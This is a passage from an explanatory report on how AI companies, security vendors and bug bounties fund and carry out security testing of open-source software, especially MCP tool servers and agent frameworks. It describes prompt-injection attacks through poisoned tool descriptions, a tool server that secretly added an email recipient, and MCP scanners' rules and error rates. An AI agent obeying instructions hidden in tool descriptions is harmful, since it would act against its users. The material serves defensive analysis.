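At OpenSSF's rate of $300,000 per person-year, a week of an engineer's time is worth about $5,800, a little over a quarter of the cost of Alpha-Omega's average audit. With the models, the engineer can cover more code in that week. Some projects have had much more help than a week of one engineer's time. Trail of Bits put its whole research team on the launch. A later update to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes a two-month effort to deal with critical flaws in the programming language PHP, in which PHP's maintainers led the fixes. Neither company's launch announcement states what the engineers' work costs or who pays for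 it.

Some of the engineers' work remains useful after they leave. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes how they added an automatic security check to python.org's development process and fixed everything it flagged. But when they privately reported eight problems in aiohttp, a Python networking library, its maintainers had to write and merge the fixes themselves. They fixed all eight within hours, though a volunteer with a day job might have needed weeks.

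### Anthropic's cash and credits

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave a small group of organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that the project also donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations. At OpenSSF's rate, that would pay about 13 people for a year.

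One participant was the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, its staff scanned 230 repositories in three days in August with the help of a donation from Anthropic. They passed the findings to the projects that own the code, and those projects were still making repairs when the foundation published its account.

The same month, Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which will give $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help maintainers. A volunteer who maintains one tool server would therefore have to find an organisation willing to take the project on. The fund supports three kinds of work: patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating scanning and patching in ways that others can copy, and redesigning software to prevent whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a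 few large pilot grants.

Individual maintainers can apply to a separate programme, Claude for Open Source, for six months of the Claude Ultra subscription.

### How OSS Scanner works

Checking what the models find takes people much longer than running the models. By October 2026, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That month it launched OSS Scanner, which skips human review for projects that opt in. The service resembles Google's OSS-Fuzz but uses a language model instead of a fuzzer.

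A project's core maintainers enrol by submitting a request on GitHub. They can say what to test, which inputs might come from an attacker, how to rate severity and what sort of patches they want. Anthropic scans the code on its own machines and emails them a bundle of reports that explain each suspected flaw and how to reproduce it, often with a proposed patch. It later rescans the code for new flaws and any it missed earlier. How often it does so depends partly on demand and on how widely the project is used.

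Anthropic's AI security scans are free for open-source maintainers, who can pause the service or leave it. Findings that Anthropic hasn't checked carry no 90-day deadline for publication, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. If Anthropic validates one later, a 90-day period may begin when it tells the maintainers.

Cornelißen (2026) argues in *OSS Scanner* that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, and that whether it also solves the maintainers' problem depends on how much time they have. This is a fair description, since Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Reporting flaws directly to maintainers, without an independent check, has also become the usual route. It accounted for about 63% of the flaws reported to them by early November, according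 to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

### How accurate are the reports?

Penetration testers, who attack software with its owner's permission, assessed 97 findings in 48 projects from an early version of the scanner. Anthropic said that 85 findings (88%) met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or duplicated, and one was false.

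The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had a quite different experience. In early November they received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that they confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be "just bugs" and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have created the flaw the report warned about.

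These results conflict less than they seem to. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified something that needed fixing. The accuracy check covered only findings rated high or critical, and the scanner rated 44 of the curl findings low and one medium, so the check would have included none of them. The curl project had also recently tightened its criteria for what counts as a vulnerability.

Stenberg complains that the scanner far too often labels ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. About 80% of its reports to curl were classed as "just a bug", compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received from all sources earlier in the year. The label matters because maintainers have to assess the security impact of every supposed vulnerability before they can treat it as routine. Stenberg also found the reports much too long and the problems mostly theoretical. He wrote that it would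 be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

Anthropic acknowledges that its reports can overstate severity or misread a project's security assumptions. Other companies' models make the same mistakes, and Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical without guidance. Documentation for the Python encryption library pyca/cryptography already explained what the project does and doesn't treat as a security problem, which dramatically reduced false alarms. But somebody has to write such documentation, and most of the AI projects in Alpha-Omega's review lacked even a security policy.

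Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was much happier than Stenberg. Pogorelec quotes him as saying that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He especially valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can check them straight away. OpenSSL pays engineers whose work includes checking reports.

### Google and Microsoft

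Google offers less to outside projects than it uses itself. *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) describes two AI tools, Big Sleep and CodeMender, that find and fix flaws in Google's own systems, including Chrome. Google is extending a research effort called Sec-Gemini to open-source projects, and maintainers can express interest through a form. The announcement gives no budget or rules for acceptance, so Google's older OSS-Fuzz service is still a more definite offer.

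Microsoft contributes mainly through GitHub, which it owns. According to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*, more than 280,000 maintainers are eligible for its free services. These include the coding assistant Copilot Pro, automated testing through GitHub Actions, code scanning, and Autofix, which proposes repairs. This is by far the broadest offer, and the easiest for the maintainer of a small tool server to use. It consists of tools, so the maintainer still has to read the warnings and review the repairs.

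| Programme | Cash | Labour | Models, tools and credits | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the Planet | None listed | One engineer for a week, including patches | Six months of ChatGPT Pro; model credits | Selected applicants |
| Project Glasswing | $4 million | Some help with scanning and patching | Early model access; credits for foundations | Selected organisations |
| Defender Advantage Fund | None | None | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help maintainers |
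| OSS Scanner | None | No human review of reports | Free periodic scans | Established, critical projects that opt in |
| Claude for Open Source | None listed | None listed | Six months of Claude Ultra | Maintainers and contributors who meet set thresholds |
| Sec-Gemini | None listed | None listed | Research tools | Projects that express interest |
| GitHub's free services | None; a separate fund pays $10,000 per project | None listed | Copilot Pro, Actions, code scanning, Autofix | Over 280,000 maintainers |

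### Why credits don't replace maintainers' time

Maintainers can spend Anthropic's $35 million in credits only on running Claude, so the credits can't pay people for their work. The same amount in cash would pay about 117 people for a year at OpenSSF's rate. The credits also probably cost Anthropic less than $35 million to provide, since a company normally charges more for the use of its models than it spends on computing.

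Credits can add to maintainers' work. If curl's maintainers spent two hours on each of the 45 reports, they would spend 90 hours, worth about $13,500 at OpenSSF's rate, confirming five minor vulnerabilities and identifying 36 ordinary bugs. They would then have to fix them. Another round of free scanning could create similar work.

Maintainers can also use models to save time. Trail of Bits says that even simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicate reports, and that automating this removes most of the noise. The firm found false alarms and exaggerated severity harder to handle. After a week of Patch the Planet, it concluded that finding bugs was now the easy part, and that the expensive work was confirming them, writing patches that maintainers would accept and coordinating disclosure.

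Credits are therefore worth most to organisations that already have staff. Apache had security and tooling teams ready to run the scans and route the findings. A volunteer with two free hours a week may get more from a tested patch than from thousands of dollars' worth of scanning. This is a good reason for the Defender Advantage Fund to give credits to organisations, as long as some of them help small projects.

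### What the companies get in return

AI companies want agents that customers will trust. They also sell security products, and finding a flaw in a famous open-source project is good advertising for those products. In the post that announced the $35 million in credits, Anthropic told its business customers that they could now scan their own code with Claude Mythos 5 through Claude Security, at the usual charge for model use. OpenAI is trying to build a substantial cybersecurity business and has held early talks about buying Trail of Bits, according to The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business*.

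The companies also helped create the problem they are offering to solve. Trail of Bits says it runs Patch the Planet because anyone can now file a bug report with an advanced model, and maintainers can't keep up. The companies earn money when people use their models, while unpaid maintainers deal with many of the resulting reports. Anderson would expect this arrangement to cause trouble. Free engineers and subscriptions shift some of the cost back to the companies, but only for a few projects.

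AI companies also benefit when defenders patch the most important software before a stronger model is released, because there is less risk that customers will use the model to break into systems. This interest largely coincides with the public's, but it gives companies more reason to help secure old, widely used infrastructure than new tool servers.

OpenUK, which represents Britain's open-source industry, objects that commercial programmes limit who can use the strongest models, and that some also limit fixes to subscribers or members. Anthropic says it limits access because attackers can do much less with a finished patch or alert than with direct access to the model. That seems reasonable, but the restriction means a maintainer enrolled in OSS Scanner can't use the same model to rerun a scan or look for related flaws.

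VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) suggests that Glasswing was largely a marketing campaign and complains that OSS Scanner shifts validation to maintainers. VulnCheck sells security products itself. OSS Scanner does leave validation to maintainers, although only projects that enrol receive its reports. The marketing claim is harder to reconcile with the number of flaws fixed. By early November, maintainers had patched 629 of the flaws Anthropic reported, and Patch the Planet's public count has reached 472 accepted patches. Anthropic (2026) does concede that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

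Maintainers' published comments about Patch the Planet are very favourable. One said the programme found nine new vulnerabilities in four days, even though the project had been audited the year before and "countless people" had run AI audits since. Another said its findings were accurate, whereas other AI-generated reports usually identify a real bug but misunderstand the project's security model. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so they probably show the programme at its best. Even in this selection, one maintainer said it would take a while to get through all the findings.

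Stenberg's account is better evidence about OSS Scanner, because he published it on his own site and criticised the service. He still thought the reports were high quality, though too quick to call things vulnerabilities. Together, the accounts suggest that the help is real and that much of its value depends on human review. A company's self-interest doesn't make a patch worse. It is more likely to affect which projects get help, and to encourage companies to publicise the flaws they find, which models can do easily, more than the flaws they fix.

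### Does agent software qualify?

Anthropic's OSS Scanner accepts established projects that are critical to infrastructure and users' security. *OSS Scanner* lists the selection factors, which include a project's age, its number of users, how many other projects depend on its code and whether it handles input from strangers. Brand-new projects typically don't qualify.

The agent OpenClaw is an awkward case because it was less than a year old when OSS Scanner launched, yet few projects of any age are so popular. Peter Steinberger began it as a weekend project in November 2025, and by late August 2026 it had about 388,000 stars, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Anthropic judges each application individually, so OpenClaw would have a good chance of being accepted, as would older frameworks such as LangChain and the official MCP development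 kits.

A mail server with one maintainer would have a poor chance of being accepted. It reads text from strangers, which counts in its favour, but it has few users and little other software depends on it. Anthropic also expects enrolled projects to keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, which a single maintainer might struggle to do.

Claude for Open Source has more precise rules, with Anthropic inviting maintainers whose packages have at least 500 dependent repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 downloads a month. postmark-mcp peaked at about 1,500 downloads a week, which is about 3% of the monthly download threshold. A legitimate mail server with the same number of downloads would fall equally short. Tool servers are also at a disadvantage on the other two measures, because people mostly run them directly rather than build other packages on them.

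Patch the Planet's published terms don't exclude new projects, and its work has already included some agent software. The public list of fixes from Trail of Bits has 16 entries for OpenClaw, but none for a tool server or another agent framework. That list names fewer than half of the codebases under review, so other agent projects may be under review too. Anthropic's public CVE records cover software such as the encryption library wolfSSL and the office suite LibreOffice, but no agent frameworks or tool servers.

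The rules have good reasons behind them, since a young project may replace the faulty code before anybody has finished checking the report, and a scan is of little use to a maintainer who can't respond. But the rules leave most tool servers with general-purpose tools and no one to help use them. A recipient of the Defender Advantage Fund could fill this gap by scanning many small servers, checking the results and sending only tested patches. It would need cash to pay people to check the results.

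### What happens if a company stops?

Much of the help is for a fixed period. The engineer leaves after a week, and the ChatGPT Pro and Claude Ultra subscriptions last six months. Anthropic calls its wider security effort "a long-term commitment", but companies' priorities can change, as Aeva Black said they did after the Log4Shell pledges. If OpenAI did buy Trail of Bits, it would control both the models and the engineers behind Patch the Planet.

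Patches, new tests and fuzzing harnesses stay with the project whatever happens to the sponsor. The AI-assisted workflows that Trail of Bits built for sorting reports are less certain to last, because somebody has to pay for the models they use once the credits run out. If OSS Scanner stopped, its past reports and any resulting fixes would remain, but nobody would be scanning new code, and attackers could still use other models to search that code for vulnerabilities.

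If an AI company ended its programme, a famous project would probably find another sponsor. The curl project, for example, is already in both Patch the Planet and OSS Scanner. A small project that gets into one programme may have no alternative. Anthropic also knows of many flaws that its reviewers have confirmed but that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report. If it ended its programme, someone would still have to tell the maintainers about them.

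## How do security companies earn money from testing free software?

Security companies often test open-source agent software without charging its users or maintainers. They hope to recover the cost by selling monitoring, filters or repaired code to large businesses that run agents. Some of the best-known findings came from this kind of testing, including Koi Security's discovery of the malicious line in postmark-mcp and Cyata's discovery of the flaws in Anthropic's Git server.

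### A free scanner that leads to a paid platform

Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, gives away a scanner called Agent Scan. It finds the tool servers and skills installed on a computer and checks them for problems such as prompt injection. Snyk also offers a background mode that regularly scans employees' machines and reports to Evo, its platform for company security teams. Snyk hopes that after developers try the free scanner, their employers will pay to monitor all employees' machines.

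The free scan depends on Snyk's servers. According to Real Python, users need an account and an access token, and free accounts have a monthly limit on tests. In October 2026, Toolradar listed 200 tests on the free plan, $25 a month for the Team plan and $1,260 a year for the next plan up. Large companies have to ask for a price. According to an older listing on GitHub, Snyk offered unlimited tests for open-source projects and 200 a month for private ones, so owners of private code were funding the free tests of open-source projects.

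Agent Scan began in April 2025 as mcp-scan, a free tool from Invariant Labs, which Snyk later bought. The code is still public under the Apache licence, and Ecosyste.ms recorded a change to it as recently as 26 August 2026. But GearScope's *Snyk Agent Scan* describes a May 2026 test in which the program, run without a token, could find installed components but couldn't run the security analysis. With a token, it sends tool descriptions to Snyk. Anyone may copy the program, but a copy without access to Snyk's service would lack its most useful part.

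Cisco's MCP scanner is free and open source. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for MCP, the scanner combines fixed text rules, a language model's judgement and checks from Cisco AI Defense, a commercial product. Customers who like the free scanner may buy Cisco AI Defense.

Business customers cover the cost of both scanners, and anyone who runs a scan can benefit. The public project gets a fix only if a user reports the warning and a maintainer acts on it.

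### Published research as advertising

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs flaws. In early 2026, the company spent a couple of weeks testing OpenClaw. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company found 15 of the project's 73 published flaws. One was critical, nine were high severity and five moderate.

The critical flaw was in an extension that let people phone the agent. OpenClaw checked each caller against a list of permitted numbers, but the check accepted callers with no number, so an anonymous caller could reach the agent and use its tools. Most of the serious flaws were similar mistakes in deciding who may give the agent orders.

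OpenClaw patched all 15 flaws that AISLE reported, so every user got the fixes for free. AISLE paid for the research and used its announcement to invite businesses to see what its system could find in their own code. In the same announcement, it ranked everyone who had reported OpenClaw flaws, with itself first and the next reporter on nine. In September, AISLE advertised that it had found six flaws in curl, and said in the headline that OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. On its *Claude Security* product page, Anthropic likewise cites more than 500 flaws found in open-source software.

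Advertising avoids part of the free-rider problem, because AISLE can benefit from a finding even if no OpenClaw user pays for it. But the benefit depends on people having heard of the project, so fifteen flaws in a little-known mail server would have been much less useful to AISLE's sales staff. OpenClaw had 200,000 GitHub stars at the time, and Fort says AISLE still spends most of its effort on software such as OpenSSL, curl and the Linux kernel.

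### Free scans on request

Knostic, which sells protection for agents and coding assistants, offers to scan open-source projects for free. Its tool, OpenAnt, uses a language model to look for flaws, then attacks the code to check each suspected flaw before reporting it. According to Evron's *Free LLM-based Vulnerability Scans for Open Source Projects*, maintainers can request a scan by email or run the open-source tool themselves.

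Knostic pays to scan open-source projects and gets publicity for its commercial product. It scans projects in the order they apply. This is fairer to small projects than some of the AI companies' programmes, which require a minimum number of downloads. Each project gets its results, but the maintainer still has to write any patches.

### Gateways that filter tool calls

A gateway sits between an agent and its tool servers, reads the messages that pass between them and blocks any that break its rules. A company could use one to stop its agents from sending files to outside addresses. Invariant Labs built a gateway called Guardrails, which *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes as sitting between agents, language models and MCP. Another design, MCP-Guard, starts with quick checks and sends only doubtful messages on to slower checks.

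A gateway is easier to sell than an audit because it protects only the traffic of the company that runs and pays for it. The gateway doesn't fix the public project, and a customer who feels protected has less reason to pay for a fix.

Gateways also can't inspect what happens inside a tool server. A gateway in front of postmark-mcp would have received only an ordinary request to send an email, because the server added the hidden recipient afterwards. Stopping the attack would have required checking the server's outgoing connections.

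### Subscriptions to repaired packages

Some companies sell fixes for the flaws that testing finds. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell in May 2026, and Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, unveiled Athena in June. Chainguard's head of security, Quincy Castro, told Poireault that banks were using AI to find flaws that they were "not equipped to fix".

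Lightwell is backed by $5 billion, about 700 times what Alpha-Omega spent in 2025. That money covers business software in general and probably several years of work, but the difference suggests that companies will invest much more when they can charge for the result. Red Hat engineer Máirín Duffy said Lightwell's purpose is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers. Packages that none of those customers use, including most tool servers, are unlikely to get much attention.

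The seller largely decides whether non-customers get the fixes. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache let a company repair a package and sell the result without contributing the repair to the original project. Contributing it saves the company from maintaining a private copy, but customers have more reason to subscribe if the fix isn't public. A seller can also publish the fix and charge for speed, testing and support, much as OpenSSL does with its contracts. OpenUK has complained about fixes that only subscribers can use, which suggests that some companies withhold them.

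### What an MCP scanner checks

Most MCP scanners start with the tool descriptions because they can get them by asking the server for its list of tools. The simplest method compares each description with fixed text patterns. One of Cisco's rules looks for phrases telling the model it must call a particular tool, since an attacker's hidden instruction might say the same. Cankurt's *MCP Server Security Audit 2026* found that this rule also flagged Context7, a popular server that simply tells the model which of its tools to call first.

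A language model can judge the wording of a tool's description better than a fixed pattern can, but it still relies on what the author wrote. This explains why Sun and colleagues, who ran Cisco's scanner with a model as judge, found that it flagged harmless tools with accurate descriptions of powerful functions and missed flaws in the code.

**Code checks** can also use text patterns, for example to find a line that runs a system command. Data-flow analysis traces whether outside text can reach that line without the program making it safe first. It takes more computing than pattern matching and has to be set up for each programming language, but it removes many false alarms.

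Some scanners also look for changes after approval. The official MCP registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a scanner must keep its own copy to compare with the current one. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 8,900 registered servers with more than one version. In 40.6% of them, the description or destination had changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host.

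Most of these changes were probably routine, and the 40.6% includes ordinary rewording. But a routine move looks the same as a takeover in a registry, and installed software gets no warning of either. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published, so a scan at installation can be out of date within hours.

Configuration checks test settings, such as whether a remote server requires a login. Cankurt tried one scanner, mcp-audit, on ten remote servers. It flagged seven for having no login, and four of those were open to anyone. The other three required a login, though the requirement was missing from their published settings.

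Checking live behaviour is harder. A scanner has to start a local server just to list its tools, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* that malicious start-up code will run before the scan finishes. Snyk's scanner now asks for permission before contacting each server, according to TypingMind's copy of its instructions. In background mode, it doesn't start local servers unless an administrator tells it to.

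A server can also behave well during a scan and badly later. Live attacks like Padilla's reveal more, but Padilla has not yet measured how often the testing program gets a result wrong.

### How accurate are the scanners?

Cankurt ran Cisco's text rules on 33 local servers with 433 tools and reviewed all 27 warnings by hand. Only six pointed to a genuine concern. The true number may be lower, because Cankurt elsewhere calls one of the six a false alarm, and several of the others describe tools that are powerful by design. For example, a tool designed to search a user's files could find passwords.

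Zhao and colleagues instead tested whether scanners catch malicious servers. They generated 120, ten for each of 12 kinds of attack. Invariant's mcp-scan caught four, all with poisoned tool descriptions, the attack it was mainly designed to find. The test dates from September 2025, so Snyk's current version may do better.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the code and settings, did much better on malicious code but did poorly on subtly misleading text. Each scan cost about $0.50 and took ten minutes. At that price, scanning all 21,643 servers in the official registry would cost about $11,000, less than Alpha-Omega pays for an average audit, though checking the results would cost much more than the scans.

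Skill scanners also miss malicious skills and flag harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) found that Cisco's skill scanner, run locally, caught 6.5% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. A rival, SkillFortify, caught 55% but wrongly flagged 42%. At those rates, in a registry of 10,000 skills with 100 malicious ones, Cisco's scanner would catch six or seven and raise about 40 false alarms, while SkillFortify would catch 55 and raise nearly 4,200.

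Scanners rarely agree on which skills are suspicious, so running several doesn't give a clear answer. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on skills from the ClawHub registry. More than half of the skills (35,600) were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468, or 0.7% of the total, were flagged by all three. A company could use the same results to report that most skills are suspicious or that hardly any are.

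Scanner results are weak evidence of whether a skill is safe, whether one scanner flags it or none do. *After the Party* (2026) checked three scanners against 276 judged cases. Depending on the scanner, 51% to 75% of its flags were correct, and it caught 22% to 61% of the skills that should have been flagged. After weighting, about 24% of the cases that no scanner had flagged should have been flagged.

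A study's results can depend on which scanner it uses. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) used mcp-scan on 1,899 servers and reported poisoned tool descriptions in 5.5% of them. Kraishan searched 14,353 servers with text patterns that skip defensive wording and found no poisoned descriptions. Kraishan's patterns could miss a disguised attack, and mcp-scan may have flagged harmless instructions like those in Context7. The true rate is probably closer to zero than to 5.5%, at least for obvious attacks.

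Better-designed rules can still work well. About 90% of the flagged servers that Li and Gao checked by hand had a real flaw. Kraishan's simpler patterns were right about command injection in only 7 of 42 cases, but right about missing version limits on outside packages in 39 of 42. Scanners are much more reliable when the problem is visible in a line of text than when finding it requires predicting what a program will do with that text.

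### Where the 43% figure comes from

Articles about MCP often repeat that 43% of tool servers allow command injection. The security-testing company Equixly published the figure in *MCP Servers* (2025) on 29 March, four months after MCP's launch. Equixly had spent a month testing some of the most popular servers, and reported command injection in 43% of them, unrestricted fetching of web addresses in 30%, path traversal in 22% and other problems in 5%.

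Equixly gives neither the number of servers nor their names. Three servers out of seven would round to 43%.

The four percentages also add up to exactly 100. Shares of servers would be unlikely to do so, because one server can have several flaws and another none, so the percentages are probably shares of all the flaws found. In that case, 43% of the flaws were command injection, and the figure doesn't show how many servers had one. This would fit the later records that He and colleagues collected, where command injection is among the most common types of published MCP flaw.

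Other writers have repeated the figure without these doubts. SuperAlign gives it as the share of all implementations tested. Whoff, in *I Scanned 50 Open-Source MCP Servers. Here Is What I Found*, reports the same 43% for a different group of servers. But each of 50 servers is 2% of the total, so every percentage should be even. Four of Whoff's five percentages, including the 43%, are odd, so they can't be shares of 50 servers.

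The security company Trend Micro provides a better estimate. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes how the company's researchers used an AI agent to search about 19,000 MCP repositories. The agent reported 17,558 flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers had another model check a random sample of 2,287, then reviewed the 438 that remained. They confirmed 93, or 4.1% of the sample.

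Oliveira and Fiser estimate that 3.1% to 8.6% of repositories have an exploitable flaw, but their calculation has a mistake. They apply 4.1%, the share of reported flaws that were real, to the 19,000 repositories instead of the 15,000 reported flaws. The correct calculation gives about 610 real flaws, in at most 610 repositories, or 3.2%, not counting any flaws the agents missed. About 22.5% of the confirmed flaws let an attacker run code, often through command injection. By the same calculation, at most 0.7% of repositories have a flaw of this kind.

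| Source | Sample | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equixly | Unknown number of popular servers | Command injection, possibly as a share of flaws | 43% |
| Enkrypt AI | More than 1,000 servers | Command injection | 28% |
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers | Any conventional security flaw | 7.2% |
| Oliveira and Fiser | About 19,000 repositories | Flaws that let an attacker run code, recalculated | Up to 0.7% |
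| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Confirmed command injection, path traversal or internal requests | 0.3% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers | Command injection, corrected for false alarms | 0.18% |

The two highest flaw rates come from companies that sell security for AI or software. Enkrypt AI built its own scanner and found a critical flaw in about a third of the servers it tested. The three lowest rates are all below 1%, and each is based on some check of whether the flaws were real.

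Those low rates have weaknesses too. Kraishan's correction removes false alarms but doesn't account for missed flaws. A check of 120 unflagged files found no missed command injection, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting 1% of files. Even so, Equixly's figure is a poor guide to how many tool servers in general need repair, and the company may have tested an unusually bad group of early servers.

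### Exaggeration and useful work

Security companies have a reason to publish frightening numbers, since worried readers may become customers. OX Security reported up to 200,000 vulnerable instances of MCP software, and just over 7,000 publicly accessible servers, on a page advertising a webinar about "Anthropic's MCP Failure". The product page *Evo Agent Scan* opens with Snyk's finding of prompt injection in 36% of skills. Because scanners disagree so much, a company can get a high number by choosing a sensitive scanner.

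A company can exaggerate the number of vulnerabilities without being dishonest. If Trend Micro had stopped after its first scan, it could have announced 17,558 vulnerabilities, nearly one for each repository. Instead, it paid people to check the results and published a much less dramatic figure. Trend Micro sells security products too, so companies that do commercial research don't always exaggerate. But checking costs money and makes the headline less dramatic, so other companies have reason to skip it.

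False alarms also create work for maintainers who never asked for the scan. They have to answer users who have read that a scanner found prompt injection in the project, even if it flagged an ordinary sentence in the project's instructions. Users who see enough false alarms may start to ignore all warnings.

But much of this testing probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. OpenClaw was a few months old when AISLE examined it, and GitHub's fund didn't begin supporting the project until April. No grant programme has paid for a search of 19,000 tool servers. Even Equixly's research led to some repairs. The company says 30% of the development teams it contacted released fixes, while 45% called the risks theoretical or acceptable and 25% didn't reply.

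A report of a specific flaw with a public patch is useful whatever the finder's motive, because anyone can check it. AISLE's 15 OpenClaw findings are of this kind. A percentage is harder to check and deserves much less trust unless the company publishes its sample and the share of warnings that people confirmed.

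## Can bug bounties and outside reporters do the testing?

A security company tests whatever helps it sell its products. A bug bounty lets a sponsor direct attention to a particular project and pay only for valid reports. This can make a bounty look much cheaper than an audit, which costs the same even if the auditors find nothing. But someone also has to read the invalid reports, and in open-source projects that is usually a maintainer, who is often unpaid.

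Suppose a sponsor offers $10,000 for a critical flaw, and a language model can write a report that has a 1% chance of being right. Each report is worth $100 on average to the person who files it, so filing is profitable if the report costs less than that to produce. If a maintainer needs an hour to check each one, a hundred reports take 100 hours, worth about $15,000 at OpenSSF's rate, and reveal one flaw on average, for which the sponsor pays only $10,000. A higher reward would make reports with even lower odds of being right worth filing.

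When HackerOne, which runs bounties for many software owners, joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet, it said that automated tools had made filing a report less work than confirming one.

### From false reports to too many true ones

curl's maintainers ended their bounty in January 2026 because, as Poireault reports, they were getting an overwhelming number of poor AI-generated reports. These sounded technical and mentioned real functions in the code, but described nothing an attacker could exploit. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called it "death by a thousand slops". Such a report takes longer to reject than an obviously silly one, because someone has to follow its argument through the code.

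The maintainers also moved vulnerability reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which curl (2026) soon called a mistake. They returned to HackerOne on 1 March but still offered no rewards.

That spring the reports improved. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Poireault that maintainers were now getting large numbers of genuine findings, and that this began when stronger models were released to selected defenders. OpenSSL's security team began receiving more messages at the same time. At two hours each, 70 messages a month would take 140 hours, close to a full-time job, compared with 18 hours for the previous nine a month.

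Many of the new reports described real flaws that someone else had already reported. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, said its private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Since the list is private, reporters can't check whether a flaw has already been reported. Duplicates don't improve security, but maintainers have to read them to identify them as duplicates.

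Ending a bounty removes one reason to send bad reports. It doesn't give maintainers any more time to deal with good ones.

### Sponsors pull back

The Internet Bug Bounty was a shared fund that rewarded people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software. HackerOne ran it with money from several large software companies. According to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, it had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, or a little over $100,000 a year.

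The fund required a finder to report the flaw to the project first. Once the maintainers had confirmed it, fixed it and published an advisory, the finder could claim a reward, with 80% going to the finder and 20% to the project. Maintainers therefore screened out most invalid reports before they reached the fund, and they were paid nothing for reviewing those reports.

HackerOne (2026) stopped taking new submissions on 27 March 2026, saying that the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Its policy gives no date for reopening. HackerOne still offers qualifying projects free use of its platform, which includes AI-assisted triage.

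In May, HackerOne also cut the rewards for reports already in the queue. A critical flaw now earns $2,257 instead of $9,250, and a medium one $297 instead of $1,843 (Lyons, 2026, *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards*). The project's share for a medium flaw is now less than $75, which pays for under half an hour of work at OpenSSF's rate.

The pause also ended the rewards for Node.js, which many tool servers run on. According to *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*, the project had used the fund since 2016 and has no budget to replace it. Node.js volunteers still accept and sort reports.

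Agent frameworks had a more specialised bounty platform, Huntr, which Palo Alto Networks describes as the security partner of LangChain and LlamaIndex. Palo Alto Networks bought Huntr in July 2025. Huntr is now replacing its open-source bounties with competitions to break AI systems, and intends to use the results to strengthen its owner's commercial product, Prisma AIRS. This makes commercial sense, because fixing LangChain would also help Palo Alto Networks' competitors.

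Even very rich sponsors have struggled with AI-generated bug reports. Google stopped accepting them in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Poireault's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026) reports that by October the company had paused its entire open-source reward programme because of AI submissions.

GitHub kept the bounty for its own products but made it more selective. GitHub (2026) set fixed public rewards, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, and reserved higher rewards for a VIP group. It also introduced a minimum "signal", a HackerOne score based on how good a person's earlier reports were. The minimum should reduce bad reports, but makes it harder for a newcomer with a real finding to be heard.

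### OpenClaw's 1,309 reports

OpenClaw received a great many reports without offering to pay for them. In one version of its security policy, the project says it has "no bug bounty program and no budget for paid reports" and asks people to send fixes.

GitHub recorded 1,309 security advisories for OpenClaw between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, wrote on the project's blog that the maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid, which leaves 28 unaccounted for. If each invalid report took an hour to reject, the total was about four and a half months of full-time work for one person.

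Steinberger thinks reporters mainly wanted recognition, and he calls every CVE number for an OpenClaw flaw "a career trophy". His colleague Vincent Koc, for example, told GitHub that he turned to security work because Steinberger was ignoring him. Koc is now the OpenClaw Foundation's chief architect. Lerner and Tirole's point about career rewards applies here, since the people who could help a reporter's career were certain to notice the work.

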